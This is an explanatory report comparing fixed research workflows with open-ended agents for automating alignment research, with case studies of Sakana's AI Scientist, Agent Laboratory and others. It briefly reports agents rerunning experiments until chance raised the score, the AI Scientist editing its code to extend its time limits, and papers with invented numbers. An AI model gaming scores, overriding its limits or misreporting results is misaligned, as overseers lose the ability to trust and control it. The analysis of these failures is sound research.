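# Structured research pipelines and open-ended research agents for automating alignment research

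## The two designs and how to compare them

Alignment research is the work of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build and use them intend, and of finding out whether they do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, describes it as research on shaping the motivations of AI systems and the options open to them. Much of it consists of experiments on language models. For example, a researcher might study sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. The researcher changes part of the model's training and measures whether the failure becomes rarer. Other researchers build tests for deception, examine a network's internals for signs of it, or use many such results to judge whether a model is safe to release.

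AI systems now do some alignment research, using two broad designs. In a workflow, people fix the order of the steps in advance and a model carries out each one. An open-ended agent gets a goal and some tools and chooses its own next step. For safety purposes, the comparison depends on how much useful alignment research each design yields for a given rise in a model's ability to carry out other long, self-directed tasks.

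### Why hand alignment research to AI

The case for automating alignment research rests mainly on speed. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI companies use AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which are then better at that work. In the other, safe access to capable AI improves the methods for keeping the next generation safe. If fast AI labour drives the capability loop while safety research depends on a small number of humans, Carlsmith expects disaster, at least if alignment is hard and nobody restrains capabilities. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its August 2026 experiments, saying that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. The 2025 post *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* adds that safety already gets less attention than capabilities, and that people will struggle to make superhuman systems safe without AI help. AI labour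 is also cheaper: Chen, Wen and Kirchner write in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the full report on the August experiments, that one agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour.

Some people reject the plan because they think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans make radical progress on alignment by themselves. Carlsmith attributes a strong form of this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute raise a narrower worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that even an agent that is not trying to sabotage anything will make errors on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.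 One such task is deciding how far a laboratory result carries over to a deployed model. Training on human approval then concentrates the agent's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This worry applies much less to outcome-gradable tasks, whose results a program can score, for instance on a hidden test set. Chen and Wen's team cite this worry as a reason for staying with such tasks.

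A system good enough to do alignment research is probably good at other things too. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems can radically improve safety work but cannot disempower humanity given the precautions around them. Systems in that range could probably also speed up capabilities research if someone used them for it. Software that makes a model better at every long task pushes it further towards the dangerous end of the range than software that helps only with alignment experiments. Such software is also easy to copy. Anthropic has released the code of its August 2026 system for others to use on their own models, so everyone who downloads it also gets any general gain in ability it provides.

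*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* suggests that specialised systems might be able to build evaluations at least one model generation before any system automates AI research as a whole, because building evaluations is a narrower skill and easier to turn into a procedure. This is a practitioner's guess, and no experiment supports it.

### The parts of a research system

Both designs have a base model and a scaffold. Here, "base model" means the language model inside the system, whatever training it has had. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the code, prompts, tools and memory that let the model run experiments.

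Anthropic's 2024 engineering note *Building effective agents* provides the usual wording for the difference between the designs. Workflows run models and tools "through predefined code paths", whereas agents "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The simplest workflow is a chain, in which each model call works on the previous call's output and ordinary code can check that output between calls. An agent is often simpler to build. The model uses a tool, reads the result, chooses its next action, and repeats until it judges the task finished or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns.

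The boundary is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Anthropic's category of workflows includes systems in which a central model decides, during the run, which subtasks to create and assigns them to other model calls. The code in these systems fixes only that models split the task, complete the subtasks and combine the results. Several research systems built since then also have a rigid outline with a good deal of freedom inside it.

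Either design can include human checkpoints, where the system stops until a person approves, corrects or redirects it. Anthropic's engineers recommend workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. They warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. Research seems open-ended, but much experimental work is routine enough that people have tried both designs.

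### One question through both designs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a particular change to training data makes a small model less sycophantic. The change is to add the model's own non-sycophantic answers as training examples. The idea is a real one. In the August 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods their agents proposed for sycophancy used it, on a model of about two billion parameters. They scored each method by the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

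share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If the untrained model stays truthful in 60% of test conversations and the trained model in 70%, the training has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%.

A workflow for this question might run as follows.

1. A script prompts the model for an experimental plan: how many examples, on what subjects, against what comparison.
2. The script passes the plan to a fresh model call, which writes code to make the data. The code puts questions to the small model without any hint of the user's opinion, keeps the answers, and attaches them to versions of the same questions in which the user states a wrong belief.
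3. The script trains one copy of the small model on these examples and another copy on the same number of ordinary ones.
4. The script runs the sycophancy tests on both copies, along with a check that general ability has not dropped.
5. A last model call writes up the results.

Sycophancy might fall while the trained copy also starts contradicting users who are right. If one of the tests happens to cover this, the write-up includes the result, and the workflow ends there. Its designer could have added a branch for following up side effects, but only by foreseeing that one might be needed.

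An agent gets the same question, along with a command line, a training script and access to the scoring. It may start by trying thirty prompts on the untrained model to see when it gives in to the user. It then trains the model for a few minutes on a small data set, and the score rises. To check whether the model has merely learned to disagree, the agent writes a new test in which the user is right. The model still disagrees, so the agent mixes in examples where agreement is the correct answer and trains again. By then it is testing a different change from the one the team asked about. The new recipe may well be more useful than an answer to the original question, but a reader of the final report could miss the switch. The same freedom lets an agent retrain an unchanged recipe until chance produces a better score, which is reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the score was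 meant to measure). Chen's team caught some of their agents doing this.

### Three choices that people run together

These systems differ in at least three separate design decisions: who picks the next step, where a human must approve, and who sets the question and how results are scored. People often combine these decisions into a single scale by describing systems as "structured" or "autonomous".

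Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) focus on approval in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design decision separate from capability. Their five levels follow the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A program that can only do sums but runs unattended all day therefore ranks higher than a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action.

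A system can therefore follow fixed steps and still run without human involvement. The original version of The AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, went through a set sequence from idea to finished paper without human input. This is the highest degree of autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition, since nobody takes part during the run. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places the same system at the middle level of its five-level scale, "human-verified, AI-executed", because researchers still have to judge whether the results are valid before relying on them. The two rankings are compatible because Feng and colleagues classify systems by who intervenes during the run, while the survey gives heavy weight to who vouches for the results.

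Checkpoints also vary in how much control they give. Three approvals from a tired reviewer may give less than one from a reviewer who reads the code. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among the open problems of the approver's role, because an inattentive user approves things carelessly and a misaligned agent could exploit that to gain more freedom.

Humans can still choose the question and the score when the agent chooses every step. Bowkis and colleagues sketch how this might shift over time. Early on, humans set the targets and research directions, and agents optimise for the metrics they are given. Later, agents invent the metrics and lines of research, and humans act more like a funding body reading the results of a grant. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a system of the early kind, in which people chose one question and one score but did not prescribe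 the agents' steps. The main distinction in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* is similar. It separates "pipeline automation", where AI carries out protocols that humans designed, from "research automation", where AI also takes over the ideas. The AI Scientist counts as research automation by this definition, despite its fixed steps, so the post uses "pipeline" more narrowly than this report uses "workflow".

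| System | Who picks the next step | Where a person must approve | Who sets the question and the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sycophancy workflow above, with a stop added before training | People, in code | Before training | People |
| Sakana's AI Scientist | People, in code | Nowhere during the run | A model proposes the question; people judge the result afterwards |
| Anthropic's agents of April 2026 | The agent | Nowhere during the run | People |
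| Chen and colleagues' agents of August 2026 | People fix an outer loop; the agent chooses within it | Nowhere; a second model approves the code | People |

Of the three, control over the next step seems most likely to affect what a system can do on other tasks. Code that helps a model plan, remember and recover from mistakes carries over when someone uses the scaffold for a different task. A sycophancy benchmark does not, and a programmer can quickly delete an approval step.

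### Measuring usefulness against general uplift

General agentic uplift is the gain in a model's ability to carry out long, self-directed tasks of any kind, including tasks nobody intended. To set it against usefulness, take one base model and run it twice, once in the scaffold and once in a plain loop with tools and nothing else. Then compute two differences:

usefulness gain = A(scaffold) − A(plain loop)

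general uplift = T(scaffold) − T(plain loop)

A is the model's score on an alignment task, and T is its average score on agent tasks unrelated to alignment, such as repairing software or finding facts on the web. For a fair comparison, both designs need the same tools and budget, which is easy to get wrong. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks, using a plain loop and two more structured scaffolds. One model's accuracy differed by as much as 28 points between scaffolds. But the plain loop had an interactive web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the tools may account for some of the gap.

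Subtracting the plain loop's score separates the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Leaderboards rarely do this. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that they usually report one accuracy figure per agent, so a reader cannot tell whether an improvement came from a better model, a better scaffold or a good match between them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) avoids the problem by varying model and scaffold independently on a fixed set of research tasks.

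The uplift figure needs more than one unrelated task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that agreement between scaffolds on the ranking of the same models varies from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational results. The low figure is imprecise, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58, and agreement on rankings doesn't measure the size of a gain. Still, a scaffold that looks harmless on one benchmark could look quite different on another. The tasks also need to be hard enough to show uplift, because a model that already scores near the ceiling in a plain loop has little room to improve.

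A workflow written only to run sycophancy experiments cannot book a flight or fix a bug, so on unrelated tasks it may do worse than the plain loop and show negative uplift. Testers can either count that result as it stands or rewrite the prompts and measure whether the same sequence of steps helps with other work. The second option is more informative, because someone who wanted to misuse the workflow would also rewrite the prompts. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) offers a partial model. It ran one generalist scaffold, with the same setup throughout, on three benchmarks to compare it with scaffolds specialised for each.

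In an invented example, a workflow raises a model's score on an alignment task (usefulness) by 12 points and its average on unrelated agent tasks (general uplift) by 2. An agent scaffold raises the same scores by 20 and 15. The workflow therefore adds 6 points of usefulness per point of general uplift, while the agent scaffold adds about 1.3. Switching from the workflow to the agent scaffold adds 8 more points of usefulness but also 13 more points of general uplift, or about 0.6 points of usefulness per extra point of uplift.

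The workflow has a much better ratio, but because its measured uplift is only 2 points, a small error changes the ratio a lot. If the true uplift were 4, the ratio would drop from 6 to 3. The ratio is also not enough to choose between the designs if the research needs a gain of 15 points, say because a weaker fix disappears when the team moves to a larger model. The workflow then falls short, and running it a second time does not add another 12 points. The agent scaffold achieves the needed gain but also produces 15 points of general uplift. A team that had also decided to accept no more than 5 points of uplift could use neither design, and would have to leave that piece of research to people or build something in between.

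## Sakana's AI Scientist, with and without human-written templates

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., *Nature*, March 2026) describes two modes of the AI Scientist, which differ in how much structure people supply. People write working starting code for each topic in the template-based mode, while the system writes its own in the template-free mode. Both modes do general machine-learning research rather than alignment research specifically, and both produce a finished paper.

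### From idea to reviewed paper

Every run goes through four phases in the same order. First, a language model proposes research ideas within a field the user names, writing a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan for each. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and drops ideas too close to existing work. Second, the system writes and runs code for the experiments and keeps notes on the results. Third, it writes a conference-style paper and searches the literature for citations. Fourth, a program called the Automated Reviewer prompts a language model to score the paper as a conference referee would.

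The modes differ mainly in the second phase.

### Experiments from a human template

In the template-based mode, a person supplies a small working program, such as a script that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare. The ideas are variations on what the script does. The system plans up to five experiments and runs them one after another, editing the script each time with a coding assistant, Aider. If the code crashes, Aider gets the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times per experiment. Each experiment can run for two hours, and the system uses notes on earlier results in later steps.

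Many of the AI Scientist's ideas never become papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the *Nature* paper with its supplement, gives the counts for about 50 ideas on each of three templates. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model, 81 of 154 ideas led to a complete paper. With GPT-4o only 43 did, partly because GPT-4o struggled with LaTeX, the typesetting language. Each paper cost roughly $10 to $15.

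The team closely examined one of these papers, on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The system split the network into two branches, and the error on one dataset fell by 12.8%. The main figures in the paper matched the logs, but it called a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 an "improvement". The team also doubted the paper's explanation of why the method worked. They suspected that the branches acted as a mixture of experts, a set of sub-networks that specialise in different inputs. They wrote that a human supervisor might reasonably tell the system to refocus the project on that possibility. The workflow has no step for this, and the system writes the paper once the experiments are over.

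The supplement also reports that the system sometimes tried to edit its code to extend the time limits on its experiments.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the template-based mode using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They wrote a template around a simple algorithm for recommending films and asked the system for ideas to reduce the algorithm's energy use. The system ran experiments on ten ideas of its own and two that they supplied. Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system could not fix its coding errors.

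The other seven produced papers, but four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was designed to test four values of a setting, but the system used the first value throughout and did not rerun the baseline. The novelty check rated all twelve ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique. The system also stayed close to the human-written template, adding 8% to it on average in the first round of edits and much less in later rounds.

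Beel and colleagues used one dataset, one topic and one template, so their failure rate is only a rough guide. Seven of the twelve ideas in their test became papers, which is broadly in line with the developers' own results and a better yield than the developers got from GPT-4o. Their finding that many of the finished papers were wrong is more damaging.

Writing the template took 15 human hours, and work on seed ideas and checking outputs took about 10 more. That comes to about 3.5 hours per paper, plus $6 in model fees.

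### Tree search without a template

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, gave two reasons for dropping templates. Somebody had to write a new one for every topic, and the linear experiments were short-sighted, since each change built directly on the last. The template-free mode starts with a research proposal, much like the abstract of a grant application, before any code exists. It then takes the proposal through four experimental stages, each with a stopping rule:

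1. A preliminary investigation ends when a basic prototype runs.
2. Tuning of settings such as the learning rate ends when the training curves level off and the code has worked on at least two datasets.
3. The main experiments end when the computing budget runs out.
4. Ablation studies, which remove or change parts of the method to see which ones matter, also end when the budget runs out.

Each stage has its own tree search. A node in the tree is one version of the experiment, with its plan, code, results and plots. A model writes the plan and code for each node, and the system runs the code. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. Otherwise, a model that can read images checks the plots, and the system also marks the node as buggy if a plot is misleading or unlabelled.

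The system then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and prompts the model to repair it. Otherwise, it picks the working node that GPT-4o rates as most promising and prompts the model to improve it. At the end of the stage, a model compares the candidates and selects one to start the next stage's tree. The system also repeats the selected experiment with different random seeds to measure how much the result varies by chance.

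The team adapted this search from AIDE, an earlier system for machine-learning engineering tasks. AIDE uses the search only to find code with a higher score. This part of the scaffold had already moved from one kind of task to another, which suggests that it could add to general agentic uplift.

### What the template-free mode leaves to the model

Lu and colleagues call the template-free mode "open-ended", and it does give the model more freedom. One run tested whether slowing down part of a network's learning would stop the network from relying on shortcuts, using experiments that nobody had prescribed. The system built a set of handwritten digits in which colour revealed the answer. It later added two photo datasets, rebalanced the groups in the data, and chose which parts of the method to vary in the ablations.

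The order of the work is still fixed. A single driver program uses human-written rules to move each run from ideas to experiments to writing, and through the four stages. The model decides what an experiment contains and which result to build on, but all transitions in the published design go forward, so it cannot conclude from the ablations that the hypothesis was wrong and go back for a new one. The template-free AI Scientist is therefore a workflow with a search inside some of its steps, by Anthropic's distinction between predefined code paths and self-directed processes.

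The model may also set part of the standard its work must meet. In the supplement, Yamada and colleagues instead say that the second stage ends when the code beats a baseline on metrics that a model chose just after generating the idea.

### The Automated Reviewer

Most of the evidence on paper quality comes from the Automated Reviewer. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini to generate five separate reviews of a paper's text, then combines them into one decision. Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with real ones from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their human benchmark came from NeurIPS, another leading conference, which in 2021 sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

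They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A reviewer that always rejects papers, or decides by coin toss, scores about 0.5.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |
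| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers of 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers of 2025 | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers came out after o4-mini's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the decisions on them. The Automated Reviewer matches the humans overall on these papers but makes the opposite mistakes. The second human committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. These rates imply that it accepted about two thirds of the 2025 sample, although ICLR accepted only 44%.

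The comparison has two other weaknesses. The human and automated figures come from different conferences. Also, the accepted ICLR papers were final versions while the rejected ones were original submissions, so some of the automated reviewer's measured performance may come from recognising polish.

Beel and colleagues tried an earlier version of the reviewer on ten human-written papers. It rejected nine, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. The base model probably explains the difference, since a reviewer running on GPT-4o rejected 88% of accepted papers in the developers' own tests.

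The more serious limit for automated research is that the reviewer is given only the manuscript, not the code or logs. A well-written paper can therefore get a good score even if its experiment has a hidden flaw.

### Scores by model and by amount of search

Lu and colleagues used the reviewer to grade papers from base models released between June 2023 (GPT-4) and June 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Scores rose with release date, which accounted for about half of their variation (R² = 0.517). By the reviewer's scores, papers from the newer models came close to the borderline for a conference workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference.

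Sakana AI calls this "a clear scaling law", which is a strong term for averages of three or six papers per model, all from three ideas. The fitted line also runs through papers from both modes, so it does not separate the effect of better models from that of a better scaffold. Part of the rise could also come from better writing.

The template-based results give a cleaner comparison of base models because the scaffold and templates stay the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores on the three templates ranged from 2.9 to 3.4, where 5 is a borderline accept. Llama 3.1 405B, released within weeks of it in mid-2024, averaged between 1.1 and 1.3. The choice of base model clearly matters a great deal within a fixed workflow.

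To measure the effect of search, the team kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the model that writes the code and gave the last two stages 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes in total. Average scores rose with the number of nodes, though by less than one point. Each average covers only six papers, with five reviews of each. The test shows that more attempts help, but it does not compare the tree with another way of using the same number of attempts, such as one long series of revisions. A later section discusses whether stronger models still need the tree.

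More search also increases the risk of bias from selecting results after the fact, one of four recurring faults that *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports in AI scientist systems. The others are poorly chosen benchmarks, data leakage, and misuse of metrics. A search that keeps the best of a dozen runs can easily introduce this bias, because the luckiest run may look like the best method. Repeating the winning run with new random seeds removes some of that luck, but does not help if every repeat uses the same flawed test data.

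### Comparing the two modes on one model

The plot of scores against release date seems to include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both with and without templates. Lu and colleagues report no test of the difference between the two modes, and they would have had little data for one, with three papers per model from templates and six without.

*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) compared the two versions more directly. It ran both on GPT-4o with the same 15 research proposals in AI safety and machine learning, on topics such as jailbreaks, hidden trojans and emergent misalignment. Three newer models then graded the resulting papers from 1 to 5. Gemini and Claude gave every paper from both versions a 1. GPT-5.4 gave the template-based papers an average of 1.87 and the template-free ones 1.67, a difference that amounts to three more of the 15 template-free papers getting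 a 1 instead of a 2.

Nearly every score was at the bottom of the scale, so the comparison cannot show which version is better. Each version wrote three papers per proposal, and the researchers had a language model merge them into one before grading, which may have lowered both versions' scores. Papers from FARS, a newer multi-agent system, averaged between 2.14 and 2.47. But FARS had written the proposals itself, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal had picked ones for which it had already released data.

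The template-free version cost $26 and took 88 minutes per paper, compared with $16 and 72 minutes for the version with templates. These figures exclude the time people spend writing a template. The evidence so far shows that removing the template lets people use the system on new topics with less preparation, but not that it makes the research better.

### The workshop test and the people behind it

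Papers from the template-free mode also went through human peer review. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at ICLR 2025 about methods that fail to work as hoped. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The team withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed beforehand.

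The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had the same chance as an average submission, there was a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one would be accepted, and the expected number of acceptances was about two. One was accepted, which is slightly fewer than expected, but three papers are far too few to conclude more.

The successful paper tested a training penalty meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and found that it did not help. The team later inspected the code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The two reviewers whose reviews were published asked for better motivation and broader experiments, but neither mentioned the overlap.

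People had also selected heavily before submission. Yamada and colleagues give the numbers from which they chose each paper:

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for combining familiar parts | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Calibration with wrong labels | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 | Below |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |

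At the first stage, the researchers looked for ideas that suited the workshop and that current models could realistically carry out. They then discarded experiments whose code had errors or did not test the hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length. For the paper on pests, they also chose the candidate datasets and changed the prompt to steer the system towards practical applications.

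Sakana AI describes the submissions as "unedited, fully AI-generated". UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), a news item from the university where several of the developers work, goes further, saying the system does everything "without the assistance of humans". Lu and colleagues argue that the selection did not affect the papers, because without it the same three would have existed in the same form, among many others and at a higher total cost. In their 2025 report, Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They also say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one passing paper, not how often it would.

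This defence supports Sakana's description, because nobody edited the code, results or text. It does not support the university's, because people told the faithful experiments from the faulty ones, which is part of doing research. They narrowed 37 write-ups to three submissions, one of which passed. In effect, the team had human checkpoints outside the software, after the ideas, the experiments and the drafts. Other developers have built such checkpoints into the system itself.

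A fully autonomous version would have to either submit every paper, leaving the workshop's reviewers to sort them, or let the Automated Reviewer choose. With its usual conference prompt, the Automated Reviewer rated all three submissions below the acceptance threshold. After the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had also favoured. This is encouraging, but the test covered only three papers, which people had already selected. If alignment research is short of skilled people, the time they spend sorting drafts counts against the system's usefulness.

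### What stronger models have changed

The base models in all of these tests are now old. The workshop papers date from before the release of Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet presumably wrote their code. Lu and colleagues' default setup uses Claude Sonnet 4 for code and o3, from April 2025, for ideas. Ravideshik and Kejriwal published in August 2026 but ran both versions on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the low scores they report are a poor guide to how either version would perform with a current model.

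Lu and colleagues expected many of the coding and debugging problems to disappear soon, citing evidence that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling every seven months. Progress since then has matched their prediction. Anthropic's agents of 2026 propose, run and refine their own training experiments with much less prescribed structure. Crashed experiments and broken LaTeX are therefore weak evidence against fixed workflows today. A better base model would also write better hypotheses and catch more of its own errors within each step. But it still couldn't go back and start on a new question after a surprising late result unless somebody rewrote the driver program.

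## Research workflows that stop for human approval

Unlike Sakana's AI Scientist, some research workflows include human checkpoints. These let a person correct a mistake before later steps build on it, but they take up that person's time even when there is nothing to correct.

### Agent Laboratory's seven subtasks

Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Laboratory*, built a workflow for carrying out a researcher's own idea in machine learning. A person sets the question, and the system returns a report and the code behind it. The work goes through seven subtasks:

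1. Literature review: a model searches for papers and adds the relevant ones to a list until the list reaches a set length.
2. Plan formulation: two model roles, a "PhD student" and a "postdoc", discuss the experiment until they agree on a plan.
3. Data preparation: two "engineer" roles write code to load and prepare the data.
4. Running experiments: a module called mle-solver writes, runs and revises the experimental code.
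5. Results interpretation: the student and postdoc roles agree on what the results mean.
6. Report writing: a second module drafts a paper in eight standard sections and edits it.
7. Report refinement: three model reviewers grade the paper, and the student role either finishes or returns to an earlier subtask.

The mle-solver keeps a pool of its best programs. It picks one, edits or rewrites it, and runs the result. If the code crashes, the solver tries up to three times to repair it. Another model call then scores the program from 0 to 1 on how closely its code and output follow the plan, and high-scoring programs replace weaker ones in the pool.

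Unlike Sakana's published design, Agent Laboratory lets the model return to planning in the last subtask, after it has read the finished paper, though the research question is still the one the person set. The order of the subtasks is otherwise fixed, so Agent Laboratory is a workflow in which the model makes one decision about the next step.

### Approving each subtask

Agent Laboratory has two modes. In autonomous mode, the system goes straight from one subtask to the next. In co-pilot mode, it stops after every subtask and shows a person the work. The person either approves the work or writes notes for the system to follow when it repeats the subtask, for example to add a missing paper or try another technique.

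To test the autonomous mode, Schmidgall's team had the system write 15 papers, one for each combination of five questions and three base models. Ten volunteer PhD students graded three papers each using the NeurIPS conference's review form, which has an overall score out of 10. The papers averaged 3.8, compared with 5.85 for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024.

Researchers then used the co-pilot mode to write two papers each, one on a topic of their choice and one on a question from the original five. Outside reviewers gave these papers an average score of 4.38, which is 0.58 higher than the autonomous average. The system ran mainly on o1-mini, whose autonomous papers had also averaged 3.8, so a better base model does not explain the difference. But the co-pilot averages come in steps of a quarter or an eighth of a point, which suggests that only about four researchers took part. With so few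 papers, the gain could easily be due to chance.

The outside reviewers' scores rose most for technical quality and soundness and barely changed for significance and contribution. If the gain is real, the checkpoints seem to have removed faults without making the research more important.

The researchers who guided the system were less satisfied than the volunteers who only read its papers. On a five-point scale, the researchers gave their experiments 2.4 and the tool's usefulness 3.75, while the volunteers gave autonomous papers from o1-mini 3.2 for experiments and 4.3 for usefulness. In their comments, the researchers blamed the difficulty of getting the system to do exactly what they had in mind. The volunteers had no such plan to compare against, since the survey told them to imagine that they had asked the question. The ratings therefore reflect different expectations as well as different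 papers. Still, the researchers' complaint is reasonable, because users can steer the system only by sending work back with notes.

Switching to autonomous mode removes all of these approvals. *AgentRxiv* (2025), a later project built on Agent Laboratory, used only that mode. The mle-solver can also work by itself. Schmidgall's team tested it on ten competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and it earned four medals. The general coding agent OpenHands and the search system AIDE earned two each. The scaffold may not explain the whole difference, because the systems did not all use the same base model and the mle-solver received advice distilled from Kaggle notebooks. But the mle-solver works on other tasks without any checkpoint, so it may add to general agentic uplift.

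### The system's ratings of its own papers

If a model could judge the work as well as a person, a workflow would need fewer human checkpoints. Schmidgall's team compared the volunteers' scores with those of a model reviewer adapted from Sakana's:

| Base model | Model fees per paper | Running time | People's overall score | Model reviewer's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.33 | 19 minutes | 3.5 | 6.2 |
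| o1-mini | $7.51 | 60 minutes | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| o1-preview | $13.10 | 103 minutes | 4.0 | 5.9 |

The model reviewer gave the average paper a 6.1, slightly above the score of an accepted NeurIPS paper, while human reviewers scored it about two points below an accepted paper. The human and model reviewers also ranked the base models in opposite orders. The differences between base models are small, and each paper had about two human reviews, but the gap between human and model scores is large for all three base models.

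Part of the gap may come from hill-climbing, since the report-writing module revises each draft to raise its score from a model reviewer of this kind. Schmidgall and colleagues themselves found the reports less satisfying than the AI Scientist's, with poorer figures, even though the model reviewer scored them higher. Such reviewers roughly agree with people about human-written papers, but that agreement did not carry over to papers that a system had revised to raise the reviewer's score.

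Report writing accounted for about three quarters of the fees with both GPT-4o and o1-preview. The experiments with GPT-4o cost 18 cents per paper.

### Letting a model decide when to ask

Stopping for approval after every subtask is tiring for the user, and many of the stops are unnecessary. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) describes a biology research system that is meant to stop only when it needs a person. In each cycle, the system plans literature searches and data analyses, runs them in parallel, updates its hypothesis and a running summary of its findings, and proposes the next tasks. Because the model chooses the tasks, it has more control over the next step than in Agent Laboratory.

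In the semi-autonomous mode, a model acts as gatekeeper after each cycle and decides whether to continue. It pauses for a person under seven conditions:

- Findings contradict each other in a way that affects the main hypothesis.
- The question is ambiguous, or the findings lead away from what the user seems to want.
- The possible next steps point in incompatible directions.
- The same evidence supports competing conclusions.
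- The hypothesis is stable and well supported, and more work would add little.
- The system has already answered the question well enough.
- The next step is a complex analysis that the user did not request, such as training a model.

By default, this mode runs for at most 5 cycles. The fully autonomous mode runs without these pauses for up to 20 cycles by default, but ends sooner if the planner has no more tasks to propose.

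Weidener and colleagues justify the pauses on the grounds that errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. The gatekeeper helps only if the error is visible. Contradictory results will trigger a pause, but a test set that overlaps with the training data tends to produce clean, consistent results. The gatekeeper could easily classify the hypothesis as well supported and pause to report success.

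Nobody has measured how well the gatekeeper times its pauses. Weidener's team benchmarked only the data-analysis component, which correctly answered 48.8% of the open-ended questions on BixBench, a set of computational biology problems. It outperformed the systems they compared it with, but this result doesn't show whether the pauses help.

### The decisions that physicists kept

Another approach is to require approval for particular kinds of action. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex to repeat a published analysis of simulated particle collisions. They then had the agent investigate an unexplained shift in the results. It did much of the planning, coding and debugging, but the researchers kept certain decisions:

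| Stage | The agent's work | The researchers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| First audit | Read the source material and list unclear details | Set the objective, the permitted tools and the rules for a fair test |
| Theory | Write the formulas in code and test them | Require validation from first principles and reject tuning to fit |
| Simulation | Build and test the software chain | Authorise production runs and major changes of configuration |
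| Unexpected results | Propose explanations and experiments to separate them | Approve the fixed definitions and judge whether the proposed tests make physical sense |
| Write-up | Organise results and draft text | Choose the claims, revise the interpretation and approve the text |

In their first instructions, the researchers told the agent to stop before running any simulations or installing software. Before the large final run, they froze the definition of the measured quantity, the rules for selecting events and the random seeds. The agent could explore other options in separate branches, but needed permission to change the frozen version.

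The final analysis reproduced four published values to within about 2% and corrected a misleading early result. In a trial with 1,000 simulated events, one selection step seemed to shift the measured quantity by 0.661. With the final definitions, the same trial gave a shift of 0.235, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The full run of 200,000 events gave 0.043, give or take 0.019. A workflow that went straight from the first trial to the write-up would have reported an effect about fifteen times too large. Much of the correction came from the larger sample, but the freeze also meant that nobody could adjust the definitions afterwards to restore the large effect.

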